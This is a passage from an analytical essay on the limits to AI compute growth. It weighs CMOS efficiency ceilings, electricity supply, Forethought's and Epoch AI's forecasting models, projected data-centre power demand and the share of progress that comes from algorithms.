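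Electricity will make up a growing share of costs if computation per dollar of hardware keeps growing faster than computation per joule. For an H100 bought in 2023, five years of electricity costs a tenth as much as the chip. If computation per dollar grows 49% a year and computation per joule grows 35%, the two costs become equal in 2046. If efficiency stops improving at the central CMOS ceiling in 2040, they become equal in about 2042. With a ceiling of ten times the H100's efficiency, they become equal in about 2034. From then on, cheaper manufacturing could at most halve the cost of computation.

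### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far AI could improve before it reaches physical limits, measured in effective compute (computation adjusted for how well software uses it). For chips, they allow two orders of magnitude of improvement within CMOS, based on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and about six near the Landauer bound, assuming each operation erases 10 bits.

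They use energy supply to estimate how much chip production could grow. They estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and they think this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow by a factor of about 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

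The software estimate starts from human learning. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, while a future model two generations beyond GPT-4 might need 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would therefore reduce training compute by 5 orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might reduce it by another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

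Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the same researchers, considers what would happen if AI took over the work of improving each of these. Progress would accelerate if doubling the research or production effort more than doubled the result, because each doubling would then take less time than the last. The odds in the table are the researchers' rough guesses and don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

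| Source of growth | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12–13 | Months to train a model | 50% |
| Chip technology | 2 for CMOS, 6 near the Landauer bound | Months to change factories and make new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | 5 on Earth | Years to build factories | 80% |

The 65% for chip technology depends on a historical estimate that each doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Forethought expects lower returns near physical limits, and the 200-fold efficiency gain left before the CMOS ceiling is only 7.6 doublings. If efficiency responded to research as FLOP per dollar did historically, less than tripling research effort would achieve that whole gain. AI-driven research could therefore get chips to the CMOS ceiling sooner, but exceeding it would require another technology.

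Two of the estimates also look high. A CMOS ceiling of 10 to 200 times the H100's efficiency leaves room for one to two orders of magnitude of improvement, not the full two assumed. AI also uses more electricity than Davidson and colleagues assumed. If all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 ran at full load, they would use nearly 1% of the world's present electricity supply, so raising AI's share to the estimate's 10 to 30% would multiply its power use by only 11 to 34.

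The delays may also be longer than months. New lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, often need new factories, so some improvements in chip technology will take as long as expanding production.

AI does not yet appear to have sped up improvements in chip efficiency. Since the H100, FP16 efficiency has grown by about 30% a year, close to the earlier trend. This is weak evidence about the future, because chips on sale in 2026 are based on design work done several years earlier.

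### How newer models treat the limit

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, includes the CMOS ceiling explicitly. It multiplies Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J by the 3.6 × 10⁸ J that a dollar would buy if electricity fell to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the result over ten years gives a maximum of about 10²³ FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware. The model starts at 10¹⁸, so it allows a 100,000-fold improvement.

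That maximum is probably too high. The starting value describes an H100 at 16 bits, but the ceiling is for 4 bits. At 16 bits, the maximum would be about 10²². The tenfold fall in the price of electricity is also optimistic, given how quickly AI's demand for electricity is growing. *GATE* warns that other bottlenecks may stop progress earlier and lets users set the maximum from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

In *GATE*, hardware efficiency H grows at a rate

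growth rate = g × (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H₀)

where g is the rate without a ceiling, H₀ is the starting value and H_max is the maximum. Growth slows from the beginning. With the default maximum, the first tenfold gain reduces the growth rate by a fifth, whereas a logistic curve would hardly have slowed at all.

The table shows the gain from 2025 to 2050 if g stays at its initial 27.5% a year. Holding g constant leaves out the model's changes in research spending.

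| Maximum (FLOP per year per dollar) | Gain by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 78 |
| 10²² | 130 |
| 10²³ (default) | 180 |
| 10²⁵ | 270 |
| No maximum | 970 |

Raising the ceiling 10,000-fold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, increases the gain for 2050 by only a factor of 3.5, while removing the ceiling from the default case increases it by a factor of more than five. The forecast therefore depends more on the assumption that hardware slows down in this way than on the height of the ceiling. Past data offer little support for that assumption, since neither the sudden slowdown after 2000 nor the fairly steady growth since then resembles this curve.

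*GATE* also limits total computation to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, so that computers don't overheat the planet. This limit is the CMOS ceiling multiplied by 1% of the solar energy that Earth receives. That 1% is more than 400 times the world's present electricity supply, and the cost of building power stations would limit an economy's computation long before it used that much energy.

An earlier model, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, limits the size of transistors instead of their energy use. It assumes that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nm. A size limit can miss an earlier halt caused by voltage, since smaller transistors don't necessarily work at lower voltages.

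### More power or better chips

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency gains account for a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, so the power these chips need is growing 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the growth comes from extra power and a third from more efficient chips.

The largest training runs have grown faster still, at 5-fold a year since 2020. Developers have run them for longer and used a growing share of the world's AI chips. That share can't grow for much longer. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, already up to a tenth of the total for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Growth in the largest runs must eventually slow to the growth rate of total computation.

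If efficiency stopped improving but power kept growing 1.8-fold a year, computation would double every 14 months instead of every 9. Power can't keep growing that fast until anywhere near 2050, so forecasts that extend its present growth to that date understate how much the CMOS ceiling matters.

### When power runs short

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by major manufacturers through 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The estimate assumes every chip runs at full load, so actual use was lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts world electricity use at about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 3,400 GW on average.

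The table shows what would happen if AI's power grew 1.8-fold every year.

| End of year | AI power (GW) | Share of present world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | 0.9% |
| 2027 | 97 | 3% |
| 2030 | 570 | 17% |
| 2032 | 1,800 | 54% |
| 2033 | 3,300 | 97% |

After about eight years, in early 2034, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now. If chip efficiency grew 35% a year from the B200's level, it would by then have reached only a sixth of the central CMOS ceiling. The date would be only 14 months later if AI's actual consumption in 2025 was 15 GW instead of 30 GW, or if the world doubled its electricity supply. If the ceiling were ten times the H100's efficiency, however, chips would reach it in about 2030, while AI's power use was still growing.

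Published projections for this decade are lower, but not drastically. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research by RAND, a US policy institute, finding that AI data centres may need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The upper figure is nearly 10% of present world electricity. Ostrovsky thinks AI data centres in the US alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Epoch AI expects the largest single training run in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

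Electricity supply may keep up for a few years. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so operators can afford new plants, and Ostrovsky describes a 140 MW data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days with gas turbines. The largest US power plant produces only about 7 GW, which limits how far a single site can grow, but developers can train one model across several sites. However, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that slow grid connections are holding developers back and that many projects with their own gas plants are still at an early stage.

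Sustaining the growth after 2030 would be much harder, because AI would be competing with the rest of the economy for power. According to Brookings, a US think tank, electricity use by all data centres has grown by 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as total electricity use. The next table uses these two rates as slower growth paths for AI's power use, rounding the rate for total electricity use to 3%.

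| Growth in power per year | Doubling time of computation, efficiency growing 35% a year | Doubling time of computation, efficiency flat |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 months | 14 months |
| 12% | 1.7 years | 6 years |
| 3% | 2.1 years | 23 years |

The CMOS ceiling therefore matters most after growth in power has slowed. Losing the efficiency gains lengthens the doubling time of computation by five months when power grows 80% a year, but by 21 years when power grows only 3% a year. If growth in power slows in the early 2030s and chips reach the central ceiling around 2040, computation would keep doubling every couple of years between those dates and then nearly level off.

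The total room for growth also limits how long the present rate can last. In the last table, that room is the possible growth in AI's electrical power since 2025 multiplied by the possible gain in efficiency over the B200. The table also shows how long computation would take to grow that much at 2.5-fold a year.

| AI's share of present world electricity | Efficiency limit | Possible growth in computation | Years of growth at the present rate |
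|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ten times the H100 | 70 | 5 |
| 10% | Central CMOS ceiling | 1,400 | 8 |
| 100% | Ten times the H100 | 680 | 7 |
| 100% | Central CMOS ceiling | 14,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 35% a year to 2050, no ceiling | 270,000 | 14 |

If computation grew 2.5-fold a year until 2050, it would increase about nine-billion-fold. Hardware could provide only a small fraction of that, even with all the world's present electricity and no limit on chips. The world could build far more power stations by 2050, but making up the difference would take more than 30,000 times the present electricity supply.

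### Where software changes the picture

Better software can produce the same result with fewer operations, so it saves energy as well as chips. It also improves every chip already in use, as *GATE* notes, while better hardware helps only those who buy it.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, finds that she came close on spending and hardware prices but expected algorithms to improve by only 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a tripling. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute, this increases effective compute 10.7-fold a year.

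Chip efficiency contributes only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If chips stopped becoming more efficient and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow almost eightfold a year. If hardware compute stopped growing altogether and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would triple each year.

Nobody knows how long algorithms can improve at this pace. *GATE* allows a 10,000-fold improvement by default, which would last a little over eight years at three-fold a year. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of 13 orders of magnitude would last 27 years at the same rate. The two estimates differ by nine orders of magnitude, while the plausible range for the CMOS ceiling covers little more than one. The limit on software therefore adds much more uncertainty to forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2050 than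 the limit on conventional chips does.

However, software progress might slow without more hardware. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research computation at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes on experiments. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, a halt in hardware progress would slow software progress too, and the CMOS ceiling would reduce growth by more than the eighth it accounts for directly.
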